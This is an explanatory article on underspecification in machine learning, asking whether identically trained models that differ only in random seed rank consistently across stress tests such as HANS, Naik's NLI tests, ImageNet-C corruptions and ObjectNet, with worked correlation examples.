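# Do Models That Differ Only in Random Seed Keep Their Ranking Across Stress Tests?

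## What is being compared when seeds are put through several stress tests?

A random seed is the number that initializes a computer's random-number generator, which determines every chance element of a training run. Repeating the run with the same code, data and settings but a new seed produces a different model. The two models usually score almost the same on ordinary test data, but their scores can differ widely on stress tests, which use data that deliberately differ from the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) documented this in image recognition, medicine and language processing. It also reported that a model's score on one stress test was often a poor guide to its score on another. How far this holds matters to anyone choosing between several models.

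### What a seed controls

A neural network is a long list of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them after each small batch of examples, which are taken in shuffled order. The seed determines the starting weights and the shuffle. In many set-ups it also determines dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step. Models that differ only in their seed are *identically trained models*.

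Most language models, and many image models, are pretrained on a large, broad dataset and then fine-tuned on a smaller one for one task. Each stage has its own seed, and the two seeds differ greatly in how much they control.

Fine-tuning starts from weights already set by pretraining, so its seed has little left to vary, but it can still change accuracy substantially. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, hundreds of times on each of four tasks. They varied only the starting values of a new final layer (2,048 weights out of 340 million) and the order of the training examples. On three of the tasks they crossed 25 starting layers with 25 orders, for 625 runs per task. On a task that involved deciding whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points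 across the runs. Holding either the starting layer or the order fixed lowered this only to 6.6 or 6.7 points. Some of the variation came from failed runs, which ended with about the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. The standard deviation was only 0.28 points on a sentiment task, which had 67,000 training examples compared with 2,500 for the sentence task.

A pretraining seed fixes every starting weight and the order of the entire training corpus. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, until they had ten seeds at each size. The seed also changed the passages the models trained on, because the software shuffled the documents before packing them into training sequences. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that, at 1.3 billion weights, changing only the starting weights and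 keeping the data order the same still caused benchmark accuracy to vary substantially.

Pretraining is expensive, so studies tend to use few pretraining seeds. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each model twenty times. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used 278 pretraining seeds, but with a small network and an artificial task about the positions of cities. In that setting, the pretraining seed had a much larger effect than the fine-tuning seed on how well the final model generalised. It matters which stage a study of "a hundred seeds" varied, because a hundred fine-tunings of one pretrained model share nearly all of their starting weights, while a hundred pretrainings share none.

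### Ordinary tests and stress tests

Before training, a developer sets aside a random part of the data and later scores the finished model on it. This is an *in-distribution test*, because its examples were collected from the same source and in the same way as the training examples. A good score is evidence that the model will do well on future data of the same kind, but it doesn't guarantee good performance on other kinds of data.

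A *stress test* uses data chosen or altered to check a behaviour that the in-distribution test does not. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds. The simplest, a breakdown by subgroup, needs no new data. The tester splits the ordinary test set by some feature and scores each part separately, for instance the accuracy of a skin-condition classifier on each skin type. A subgroup may hold only a hundred or so images, which makes its score noisy.

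Other stress tests use shifted data, which is a test set that differs from the training data in a specific way. A tester can make one by adding blur or artificial snow to ordinary photographs, or by collecting images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The *shift type* is the specific difference, such as blur, a new hospital, or misleading word overlap.

In a matched-pair test, the tester changes something in one input that should make no difference, then compares the model's outputs for the two versions. For example, a model might rate how similar "a woman is walking" is to "a doctor is walking", and then how similar "a man is walking" is to the same sentence. The score is the difference between the two ratings, which should be about zero if the model does not associate gender with that profession. The size of this difference cannot be compared directly with an accuracy,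 but it can still be used to rank models.

### Why equal scores can hide different models

Suppose a visitor wants to work out a city's taxi tariff from one receipt, which shows a fare of 10 euros for 5 kilometres. The tariff is a starting fee plus a price per kilometre, and one receipt isn't enough to determine both. The visitor could guess no fee and 2 euros per kilometre, a 5-euro fee and 1 euro per kilometre, or countless other combinations. They all predict 10 euros for a 5-kilometre ride, so more rides of that length can't distinguish them. A 20-kilometre ride can, because it would cost 40 euros under the first combination and 25 under the second. The 5-kilometre rides correspond to the in-distribution test, the 20-kilometre ride to a stress test, and the visitor's arbitrary choice of combination to the seed.

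This condition is called *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that have equal in-distribution scores but behave differently elsewhere. Let R(f) be the average error of a model f on data from the training distribution, and let F* be the set of models whose R(f) is close to the lowest attainable. Ordinary training and testing are meant to find a member of F*, but they provide no basis for choosing among its members. The model that training returns depends on incidental choices, including the seed.

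This can happen even when the form of the model is correct. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a textbook epidemic model, in which a transmission rate β and an infectious period D determine the epidemic's whole course. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate that difference but not β and D separately. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 per day with a D of 2 days. Under the standard equations, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% in the first case and under 5% in the second.

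Underspecification also differs from the more familiar kind of failure on new data in that some seeds fail and others do not. An example of the more familiar kind is that some skin-cancer classifiers have relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink helps predict the diagnosis in the training data, so training favors using it whatever the seed, and the models would probably all fail in much the same way once the ink is gone.

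### Spread and ranking

Two claims about seeds are easy to confuse. The *spread claim* is that models trained identically except for their random seed differ widely in their stress-test scores. The *ranking claim* is that a model's rank on one stress test does little to predict its rank on another.

D'Amour and colleagues designed their experiments mainly to test the spread claim. They measured how much seeds differed, whether the ordinary score predicted those differences, and whether the differences were systematic or just noise. The ranking claim takes up much less of the paper and rests mostly on correlations among image corruptions and among language tests. The most complete set of language-test correlations comes from BERT models.

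The spread claim can be true while the ranking claim is false, as the taxi example shows. Suppose the real tariff is a 4-euro fee plus 1.20 euros per kilometre. A 20-kilometre ride then costs 28 euros; the guess with no fee is off by 12 euros and the guess with a 5-euro fee by 3. The errors are 4 euros and 1 euro at 10 kilometres, and 3.20 and 0.80 at 1 kilometre. The guesses are far apart, but the one with the fee is four times closer at every distance except 5 kilometres, where both are exact. A single ride of any other length is therefore enough to show which guess is better at all those lengths.

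The fare might also include a night surcharge of 3 euros, which a daytime receipt doesn't show. If the guess with no fee happens to include the right surcharge and the guess with the 5-euro fee includes none, then on a 5-kilometre ride at night the first guess is exactly right and the second is 3 euros too low, so their order is reversed. The receipt now leaves two things undetermined, and each test depends on a different one. If the ranking claim is true of neural networks, something similar presumably happens inside them on a larger scale.

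How well the ordinary score predicts a stress score is a separate question, because the ordinary score can predict badly even when all the stress tests agree with one another.

### Five invented seeds

The table gives made-up accuracies, in per cent, for five identically trained image classifiers. Places in the order are in brackets.

| Seed | Ordinary test | Blur | Pixelation | New camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
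| 1 | 90.0 | 67 (1st) | 60 (1st) | 67 (4th) |
| 2 | 90.2 | 63 (2nd) | 49 (2nd) | 71 (3rd) |
| 3 | 89.8 | 59 (3rd) | 48 (3rd) | 75 (1st) |
| 4 | 90.2 | 56 (4th) | 47 (4th) | 74 (2nd) |
| 5 | 89.8 | 55 (5th) | 46 (5th) | 63 (5th) |
| Mean | 90.0 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Seed spread | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The *seed spread* in the last row is the standard deviation of a test's score across identically trained models, which van der Wal and colleagues also use to measure stability. For blur, the five scores lie 7, 3, −1, −4 and −5 points from their mean. Their squares add up to 100, which divided by 4 (one less than the number of seeds) gives 25, and the square root is 5 points. The same calculation gives 0.2 points on the ordinary test, so in this invented case the spread claim holds comfortably on all three stress tests.

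For the ranking claim one needs a *cross-test correlation*, a correlation across identically trained models between their scores on two tests. Spearman's rank correlation, usually written ρ, uses only the places in the order. With n seeds and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1)).

The models' places on blur and on the new camera differ by 3, 1, 2, 2 and 0. The squares of these differences are 9, 1, 4, 4 and 0, which add up to 18, so the formula gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 18)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 108/120 = 0.1. The scale runs from −1 for a reversed order, through 0 for no tendency either way, to 1 for the same order, so 0.1 means that the order on blur is almost no guide to the order on the new camera. Between blur and pixelation every difference is zero, so ρ is exactly 1, even though the spread is large on both tests.

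Pearson correlation (r) uses the scores themselves and measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. To calculate it, we multiply each seed's difference from the mean on one test by its difference from the mean on the other, then add the products. For blur and the new camera, this gives −21 + 3 − 5 − 16 + 35 = −4. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two tests' sums of squared differences, here √(100 × 100) = 100, to get r = −0.04. For blur and pixelation, r is 0.89 rather than 1, even though the seeds are in the same order, because seed 1 is so far ahead on pixelation that the points do not form a straight line. A single extreme seed can raise or lower r substantially but has a limited effect on ranks.

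Miot (2018), in *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies*, recommends rank methods when the data are not normally distributed or when one variable always rises with the other but not in a straight line. As a rule of thumb for biomedical data, he treats coefficients up to 0.3 as negligible, up to 0.5 as weak, up to 0.7 as moderate and higher ones as strong. These cut-offs are conventions, and five seeds are too few for them to be useful, because two unrelated tests would still give a ρ of 0.5 or more by chance over a fifth of the time.

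The ordinary test doesn't help a developer choose among these five models. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, note that standard practice often treats models with about the same held-out score as equivalent, which here would mean taking any of the five, or perhaps seed 2 or seed 4 for their extra 0.2 points. A developer could run just the easiest stress test if the same model did best on all of them. Seed 1 does best on both blur and pixelation, but on the new camera it scores 3 points below average and 8 points below seed 3, and a developer who had tested only on blur would have no warning of this. The developer needs to know what conditions the model will meet in use and to have a test for each one that matters.

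## Do BERT models that pass one language test pass the others?

Much of the evidence on seeds and language tests comes from one task, natural language inference. A model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must label the pair *entailment* if the premise makes the hypothesis true, *contradiction* if it makes the hypothesis false, and *neutral* if it does neither. The training examples usually come from MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a dataset from 2018. In one of its pairs, the premise is "You outwitted me" and the hypothesis is "You have never outwitted me", which is a contradiction. In another, the premise "okay well i live in Carrollton" is neutral towards the hypothesis "I have a house in Carrollton", because the speaker might rent a flat.

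### Three shortcuts and the test that exposes them

A model can label many MNLI pairs correctly without working out who did what to whom, because "entailment" is usually a good guess when the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen released HANS, a stress test with thousands of pairs for which that guess is wrong. They built it around three shortcuts, which they call heuristics.

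Under the *lexical overlap* heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor". The *subsequence* heuristic covers only hypotheses that repeat an unbroken stretch of the premise. A model using it would wrongly infer "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". The *constituent* heuristic covers only stretches that are complete grammatical units, such as clauses. A model using it would wrongly infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

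HANS has 30,000 pairs, divided into thirty subcases. Each of the three heuristics has five sentence constructions on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Contradiction and neutral count as one label, "non-entailment". A model that always followed the heuristics would therefore score 100% on one half of HANS and 0% on the other. Its overall score would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

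### One hundred fine-tunings of one BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs.

The models also agreed on most individual answers, with two chosen at random giving the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average. Models with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would agree on a little over 70%. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526. Some of those 526 look mislabelled. Others have heavy word overlap but no entailment, which suggests that all the models had learned the shortcut to some degree.

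The models averaged 96% accuracy on the HANS examples where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the right answer, and 99% on those for each of the other two heuristics. Accuracy hardly differed between seeds. The table shows ten of the fifteen constructions on which the heuristics give the wrong answer, with accuracies in per cent and seed spreads in percentage points.

| Construction | Heuristic that fails | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Seed spread |
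|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Lexical overlap | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | Lexical overlap | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | Lexical overlap | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | Lexical overlap | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | Lexical overlap | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Prepositional phrase on the subject | Subsequence | 0 | 35 | 12 | 7 |
| Relative clause on the subject | Subsequence | 0 | 23 | 7 | 4 |
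| Clause that follows "unless" | Constituent | 14 | 70 | 41 | 12 |
| Clause that follows a verb such as "said" | Constituent | 2 | 42 | 17 | 8 |
| Clauses joined by "or" | Constituent | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is the most striking because the sentences are so simple. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". One model got every pair of this type wrong and another got about two thirds right, although the two scored almost the same on MNLI.

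By contrast, every seed fails on passives and "or" sentences, so the scores have almost no spread and give no meaningful ranking. Large spreads appear only where the average is well away from 0% and 100%. A stress test that every seed fails can still reveal a problem with the training procedure, but it can't help a developer choose a seed.

### Do the HANS subcases rank the seeds alike?

The paper reports no correlations between subcases. McCoy and colleagues put the results of all 100 models online, so anyone could calculate the correlations, though it is unclear whether anyone has. For the lexical overlap category, the published spreads are enough to roughly estimate the average correlation.

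The accuracy on this category is the mean of the accuracies on its five constructions. If the constructions ranked the seeds in unrelated ways, a seed's good and bad results would partly cancel and the category's spread would be small. If they ranked the seeds alike, nothing would cancel. For five constructions with spreads σ₁ to σ₅ and correlations rᵢⱼ,

25 × (category spread)² = sum of all σᵢ² + 2 × (sum of rᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ over all pairs).

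The category's spread is 12 points, so the left side is 25 × 144 = 3,600. The squares of the five spreads in the table (17, 18, 14, 15 and 1) add up to 1,035, which leaves 2,565 for the pairs. If every correlation were 1, the pairs would contribute 65² − 1,035 = 3,190. The average correlation, weighted towards the constructions with large spreads, is 2,565/3,190, or about 0.8. Because the published figures are rounded to two decimal places, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.64 to 1.

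The ranking claim seems to be false within this part of HANS. A model that does well on swapped subjects and objects usually does well on relative clauses too. This makes sense if the models differ mainly in how much they rely on one shortcut, since a model that relies on it less should do better on every construction where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For the other two heuristics, the spreads are too small and the rounding too coarse for the same calculation to be informative.

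The total HANS score averages six categories, five of which barely vary between seeds. The best and worst seeds differ by 50 points on the sixth, misleading lexical overlap (5% to 55%), but this moves the total by only about 8 points. Ranking seeds by total HANS score therefore mostly ranks them by that one category.

### Correlations between different tests

McCoy and colleagues held the pretrained weights fixed and conjectured that models might vary even more if someone repeated the pretraining too. D'Amour and colleagues repeated it a year later, running the five pretrainings mentioned earlier and fine-tuning each result twenty times. They scored the 100 final models on HANS and on stress tests that Aakanksha Naik and colleagues had built in 2018, mostly by altering MNLI pairs.

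Naik's set covers six weaknesses:

- **Word overlap.** The phrase "and true is true" goes at the end of the hypothesis. It changes nothing about the right answer, but it lowers the share of words that the two sentences have in common.
- **Negation.** The added phrase is "and false is not true", which is just as empty but contains "not", a word that a model may associate with contradiction.
- **Length mismatch.** "And true is true" goes at the end of the premise, five times over.
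- **Spelling errors.** A word contains a typing mistake.
- **Antonyms.** One word gives way to its opposite, so that the right answer becomes contradiction.
- **Numerical reasoning.** The pairs are about quantities, and the right answer depends on a changed number or on a phrase such as "more than".

Every test except the numerical one comes in two versions. The *matched* version uses the kinds of text found in MNLI's training data, and the *mismatched* version uses other kinds. Both versions alter sentences in the same way, but the sentences are different, so comparing the two helps check how repeatable a ranking is.

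MNLI accuracy predicted these scores poorly. Across the 100 models, its correlation with HANS scores was 0.07. Its correlation with scores on the spelling-error test was higher, at about 0.4, presumably because a misspelt MNLI pair is still very similar to an ordinary one. With 100 unrelated models, correlations of up to 0.2 in either direction would often occur by chance. The range is probably wider here because the models come from five families, each sharing the same pretraining.

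D'Amour and colleagues also correlated the stress tests with one another. The table gives the most informative values from their matrix. The last column converts each correlation, r, into the chance that, of two randomly chosen seeds, the one that does better on one test also does better on the other. For roughly normally distributed scores, that chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians.

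| Pair of tests | Correlation across models | Chance of the same winner |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, matched and mismatched | 0.8 | 80% |
| Spelling errors, matched and mismatched | 0.8 | 80% |
| Negation and word overlap | 0.4 to 0.5 | 63 to 67% |
| Length mismatch, matched and mismatched | 0.3 | 60% |
| HANS and most of the other tests | near 0 | about 50% |

The two values of 0.8 show that differences between seeds can be quite repeatable. A model that handles antonyms well in one kind of text tends to handle them well in another, so its score isn't just luck with one set of sentences. A developer testing how well a model handles antonyms could use either version.

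The negation and word overlap tests both add an irrelevant phrase to the end of the hypothesis, so a model that ignores one phrase will probably be better than average at ignoring the other. The negation phrase also contains the word "not", and models trained from different seeds may differ separately in how they treat that word, which would explain why the correlation is only moderate.

HANS is the clearest case for the ranking claim. It requires attention to grammatical structure, which the spelling and antonym tests do not. A developer who knew that a seed came first on HANS could predict almost nothing about its rank on most of Naik's tests. Even Naik's word overlap test differs from HANS, despite its name. Both involve shared words, but in HANS the overlap can lead the model to answer "entailment" when it should not, whereas Naik's added phrase reduces the overlap without changing the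 correct answer.

The length result is harder to interpret. The two versions of the length test agree at only 0.3, less than negation and word overlap do, although both versions make the same alteration. Seeds may hardly differ on this test, so small chance differences in the sample of sentences could reorder them. It seems less likely that seeds differ in how they handle long premises in one kind of text but not in another.

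The same paper measured gender associations in two other tasks, the sentence-similarity rating described earlier and working out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. D'Amour and colleagues checked how closely each model's associations followed the actual share of women in each profession. They found large differences between seeds, which ordinary accuracy did little to predict. This supports the claim about spread but is much weaker evidence about ranking, because each task needed its own fine-tuning. A model that rates similarity and one that resolves pronouns have at most the same pretrained model in common, and there were only five pretrained models to compare.

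### Ten seeds each of eight models

BERT might have been unusual. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) tested eight models with ten seeds each, trained on both MNLI and SNLI, an older dataset for the same task. The models included two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa (a similar design pretrained on ten times as much data) and XLNet (a related design with a different pretraining task). The table gives mean accuracy in per cent for four of the models, with the seed spread in brackets.

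| Test | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | XLNet-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 84.7 (0.2) | 86.6 (0.2) | 90.0 (0.2) | 89.5 (0.2) |
| HANS | 62.3 (1.5) | 72.4 (1.8) | 75.9 (1.0) | 75.8 (1.2) |
| Numerical reasoning | 39.0 (3.8) | 49.6 (4.2) | 61.3 (5.3) | 62.1 (3.6) |
| Antonyms | 65.0 (0.9) | 72.3 (1.0) | 79.0 (1.9) | 84.3 (2.1) |
| Word overlap | 59.6 (0.9) | 64.5 (1.7) | 63.1 (1.7) | 67.5 (2.4) |
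| Negation | 55.4 (0.7) | 62.3 (1.6) | 60.0 (2.0) | 60.5 (3.3) |
| Length mismatch | 81.8 (0.3) | 84.2 (0.2) | 87.7 (0.2) | 87.3 (0.2) |
| Spelling errors | 76.9 (0.3) | 79.3 (0.5) | 85.7 (0.2) | 84.3 (0.3) |

The same tests are unstable across models. Numerical reasoning has the largest spread for every model. For RoBERTa-large, its spread is 27 times that on MNLI, after adjusting for test set size. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the excess to groups of similar examples that a model tends to get right or wrong together.

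Better models did not have smaller spreads. From BERT-base to XLNet-large, the average on antonyms rose by 19 points and the spread more than doubled. On negation, the average rose by 5 points and the spread grew from 0.7 to 3.3.

ESIM, a design from before BERT, is at the other end. Its ten seeds averaged 49.9% on HANS, with a spread of only 0.15 points. Answering "entailment" to everything would score 50%, so the spread is probably small because ESIM always takes the shortcut, not because it handles the test well.

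The length test has about the same spread across seeds as MNLI, a few tenths of a point. This fits the suspicion that seeds differ too little on the length test for their order to mean much. But a small spread does not explain everything, because spelling errors also have a small spread in Zhou's BERT-base models, yet the two spelling sets agreed at 0.8 in D'Amour's. The two studies used different pretrained weights and training data, and D'Amour's five pretrainings may have produced larger differences on spelling than Zhou's ten fine-tunings.

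Ten seeds are enough to show that scores vary widely, but too few to establish how tests rank the seeds. With ten independent pairs of scores, a Pearson correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Most of the values in D'Amour's matrix would be indistinguishable from chance with so few seeds.

### Checkpoints within a run are not finished seeds

Zhou and colleagues do print a matrix of correlations between tests, and it looks much like the one from D'Amour and colleagues. It measures something else. During each training run they saved a copy of the model every 500 steps, 117 copies in all. Such a copy is called a *checkpoint*. For every pair of tests, they calculated the Spearman correlation across the checkpoints of one run, then averaged over the ten runs:

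correlation of tests i and j = average over seeds of Spearman(scores on i over time, scores on j over time).

The correlation between two scores shows whether they rise and fall together during training. It is above 0.95 for MNLI and SNLI, but much lower between these ordinary tests and many of the stress tests, particularly those for word overlap and numerical reasoning.

Two test scores can be perfectly correlated within each training run and still rank the finished models in opposite orders. Suppose two runs are each tested at three checkpoints. Run A scores 50, 55 and 60% on HANS and 70, 74 and 78% on spelling errors. Run B scores 50, 58 and 66% on HANS and 70, 72 and 74% on spelling errors. Within each run, each score rises by a constant amount, so the correlation is exactly 1. But the finished model from run B is better on HANS, and the one from run A is better on spelling errors.

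Shared training progress can therefore produce a high correlation between two tests across checkpoints, even when finished seeds' scores on those tests are unrelated. This could explain the 0.95 correlation between MNLI and SNLI, since a model does badly on both when it has barely begun to learn and well on both once trained. This explanation doesn't apply to ten finished models whose scores are within a few tenths of a point of each other.

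The error can also go in the opposite direction. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on numerical reasoning sometimes jumped sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, while MNLI accuracy stayed smooth. These jumps lower the correlation within a run and are useful for deciding when to stop training. But the checkpoint matrix can't show whether the seeds that end up good at numerical reasoning also end up good at HANS.

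### Repetitions with newer models

These experiments date from 2019 and 2020, and their models are tiny by current standards. HANS is still in use. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses it to measure how much Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, relies on word overlap. But testing a newer model on HANS is not the same as repeating the comparison across many seeds.

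*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compares seeds on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of ordinary language tasks. The variance across five seeds was 18.2 on one small entailment task, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, but only 0.07 on a task about duplicate questions. No seed was consistently best. This is unsurprising because each task needs its own fine-tuning on its own data, so the same seed produces a different model for each task. These results therefore don't test the ranking claim, which is about how one finished model does on several tests.

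Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, come closer. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models with 2.7 to 32 billion weights, each on at most 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI. As each model trained, they tracked its accuracy on seven other inference datasets, including HANS.

Their method deals with the problem of shared progress. For each dataset d, they fitted a curve that predicts a checkpoint's accuracy on d from its accuracy on the ordinary test. The *residual* is the part that the curve fails to predict:

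residual on d = actual accuracy on d − accuracy predicted from the ordinary test.

They correlated the residuals for every pair of datasets, which gives a *partial correlation*. If two scores rise only because the model is getting better at the task overall, the curves account for the rise and the partial correlation should be near zero. A positive value means that checkpoints that do unexpectedly well on one dataset tend to do so on the other.

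No general pattern emerged. Some pairs of datasets had strong positive partial correlations in one model and negative ones in another. The correlations were not reliably stronger in larger models, and training on MNLI rather than SNLI made little difference. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that agreement between two tests depends on the model and its training data as well as on the tests. If that is right, we can't assume that D'Amour's figure of 0.4 to 0.5 for negation and word overlap holds for a newer model.

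Still, this gives the ranking claim only limited support. The study again compares checkpoints, with only three runs per setting, so it does not show how finished models trained from different seeds would rank. The models were also far from equal on the ordinary test. The largest OLMo2 model averaged 87.4% on MNLI but varied by 12 points across its three runs, whereas McCoy's 100 BERTs all fell within a 1.2-point range. Many of the scores were also close to the 50% that guessing would give. After training on MNLI, none of the seven models averaged more than 62% on HANS, and all four OPT models were slightly below 50% on PAWS, a dataset of near-identical sentences with different meanings. When a model is mostly guessing, changes in its scores are mostly noise, so the correlations between them could easily change sign from one model to the next without any real difference in how the models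 generalise.

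## Do image models that resist one kind of corruption resist the others?

The language tests tended to rank the models similarly when they altered sentences in the same way, but mostly did not otherwise. Image tests allow a more controlled comparison, because a tester can blur, darken and pixelate the same photographs. A model that is good at those photographs should score slightly higher on every version. This should raise the correlations between corruptions, so weak correlations are stronger evidence that resistance to one corruption does not carry over to others.

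### The photographs and their altered copies

ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 kinds of object, such as goldfish and teapots. Developers train models on about 1.3 million of them and use another 50,000 as the ordinary test. The usual score is the share of test images for which the model's first guess is right, which would be 0.1% for random guessing.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made ImageNet-C in 2019 by running software over the 50,000 test images. The C stands for corruptions, of which there are fifteen types in four groups:

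- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which are three kinds of random speckle.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 types of corruption has five levels of severity, with level 5 the strongest, so there are 75 altered copies of the test set. The correct labels stay the same because the corruptions don't change which object is in the image.

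ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues released in the same year, consists of new photographs. They paid people to photograph household objects at home in requested positions, such as a chair lying on its side. The backgrounds and camera angles are also unusual. ObjectNet has 313 kinds of object, of which 113 match ImageNet categories, so a model trained on ImageNet can be scored only on those 113.

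### Fifty ResNets and thirty BiT models

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT ("Big Transfer"), a much larger model. All 30 started from the same weights, which Google had pretrained on a private collection of 300 million images.

The BiT models differ in a training setting as well as in random seed. The starting weights of the new final layer were all zero in ten runs, drawn from a uniform distribution in ten, and drawn from a Gaussian distribution in the other ten. If one type of initialization led to worse models, it would add to the spread, and it could also produce a correlation between two tests on which those models did badly.

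The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across models in brackets. All four corruptions are at level 5.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
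| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 ResNets clearly differ more in accuracy on pixelated images than on ordinary ones. If their scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst models would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on ordinary ones. The random choice of 50,000 images could account for a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points on pixelated images, so nearly all of the observed 2.4 points reflects real differences between the models.

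D'Amour and Heller say the variation on some corruptions is "orders of magnitude" larger than on the ordinary test. The table supports one order of magnitude, since 2.4 is about 24 times 0.1. For brightness, the ratio is only about 3.

The seeds differ most on pixelated images for ResNet-50 and on low-contrast images for BiT. BiT is 37 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on low-contrast images, but its spread there is more than twice as large, so a better average does not guarantee a smaller spread, as with the language models. The three types of starting weights may have contributed to BiT's larger spread.

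### No detectable agreement between corruptions

D'Amour and colleagues also correlated the models' scores on pairs of stress tests. The 95% confidence interval for each correlation included zero, so the results don't establish a relationship between scores on any pair.

The confidence interval includes zero when the calculated correlation is between about -0.28 and 0.28 with 50 models, or between about -0.36 and 0.36 with 30. At a correlation of 0.28, the better of two seeds on one test would also be better on the other about 59% of the time. The true correlations could be somewhat higher than the calculated ones, but a correlation as strong as the 0.8 between the two antonym tests would almost certainly have shown up.

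These correlations are Pearson according to the paper's text but Spearman according to the figure caption. The discrepancy probably matters little, because with 50 models a strong relationship is unlikely to give a correlation near zero on either measure.

The choice of corruptions is a bigger limitation. The correlations cover four of the fifteen types, and the paper's appendix adds none for the other eleven. Motion blur is the only blur among the four, and none of them is a type of noise. Pixelation and contrast both belong to the digital group but have little in common, since pixelation removes fine detail and low contrast makes everything a similar shade of grey. A fairer test of whether resistance to one corruption ever goes with resistance to another would compare motion blur with defocus blur, or Gaussian noise with shot noise. It would also compare two severities of the same corruption,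 which is about as close as ImageNet-C comes to the matched and mismatched versions of the language tests.

So the experiment supports the ranking claim for corruptions that differ in kind. It says little about similar ones.

The lack of agreement is a problem for a developer who needs a model to cope with all four corruptions. If the four tests ranked 50 seeds independently, about three seeds would be in the top half on every test, and probably none in the top ten on every test.

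Taking the average of the four scores doesn't solve this, because the corruption with the largest spread dominates the average. Suppose the ResNet-50 scores are uncorrelated, as the intervals allow. The variance of their sum is then

2.4² + 0.8² + 0.7² + 0.3² = 5.76 + 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.09 = 6.98.

Pixelation contributes 5.76 of the 6.98 total, or 83%. The correlation between a seed's average and its pixelation score would be 2.4/√6.98, or about 0.91. The correlation would be 0.30 for the contrast corruption, 0.26 for motion blur and 0.11 for brightness. The seed with the best average would therefore usually be good at pixelated images and unremarkable on the rest. One category likewise determined most of the ranking by total HANS score.

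### ObjectNet and the permutation test

The ObjectNet figures instead show how well ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on the new photographs. The correlation was 0.22 for the ResNet-50 models, with an interval that includes zero, and 0.47 for the BiT models, with an interval that excludes zero.

D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to judge whether the ObjectNet results could be due to chance. Such a test shuffles the data in a way that would make no difference if there were no real pattern, then checks how often the shuffled data look as striking as the real data. For a correlation between two tests, it works as follows:

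1. Calculate the correlation between the models' scores on the two tests.
2. Keep the first list of scores as it is and deal out the second list to the models at random.
3. Calculate the correlation again, and repeat this thousands of times.
4. Count the share of shuffles whose correlation is at least as far from zero as the real one. This share is the p-value.

With few models we can do the count by hand. The five invented seeds from earlier had the same order on blur and on pixelation. There are 120 ways to deal out five different scores, and only one of them gives exactly that order, so a match this good would arise by chance once in 120 times. (An exactly reversed order would be just as far from zero, which makes it 2 in 120 if either direction counts.)

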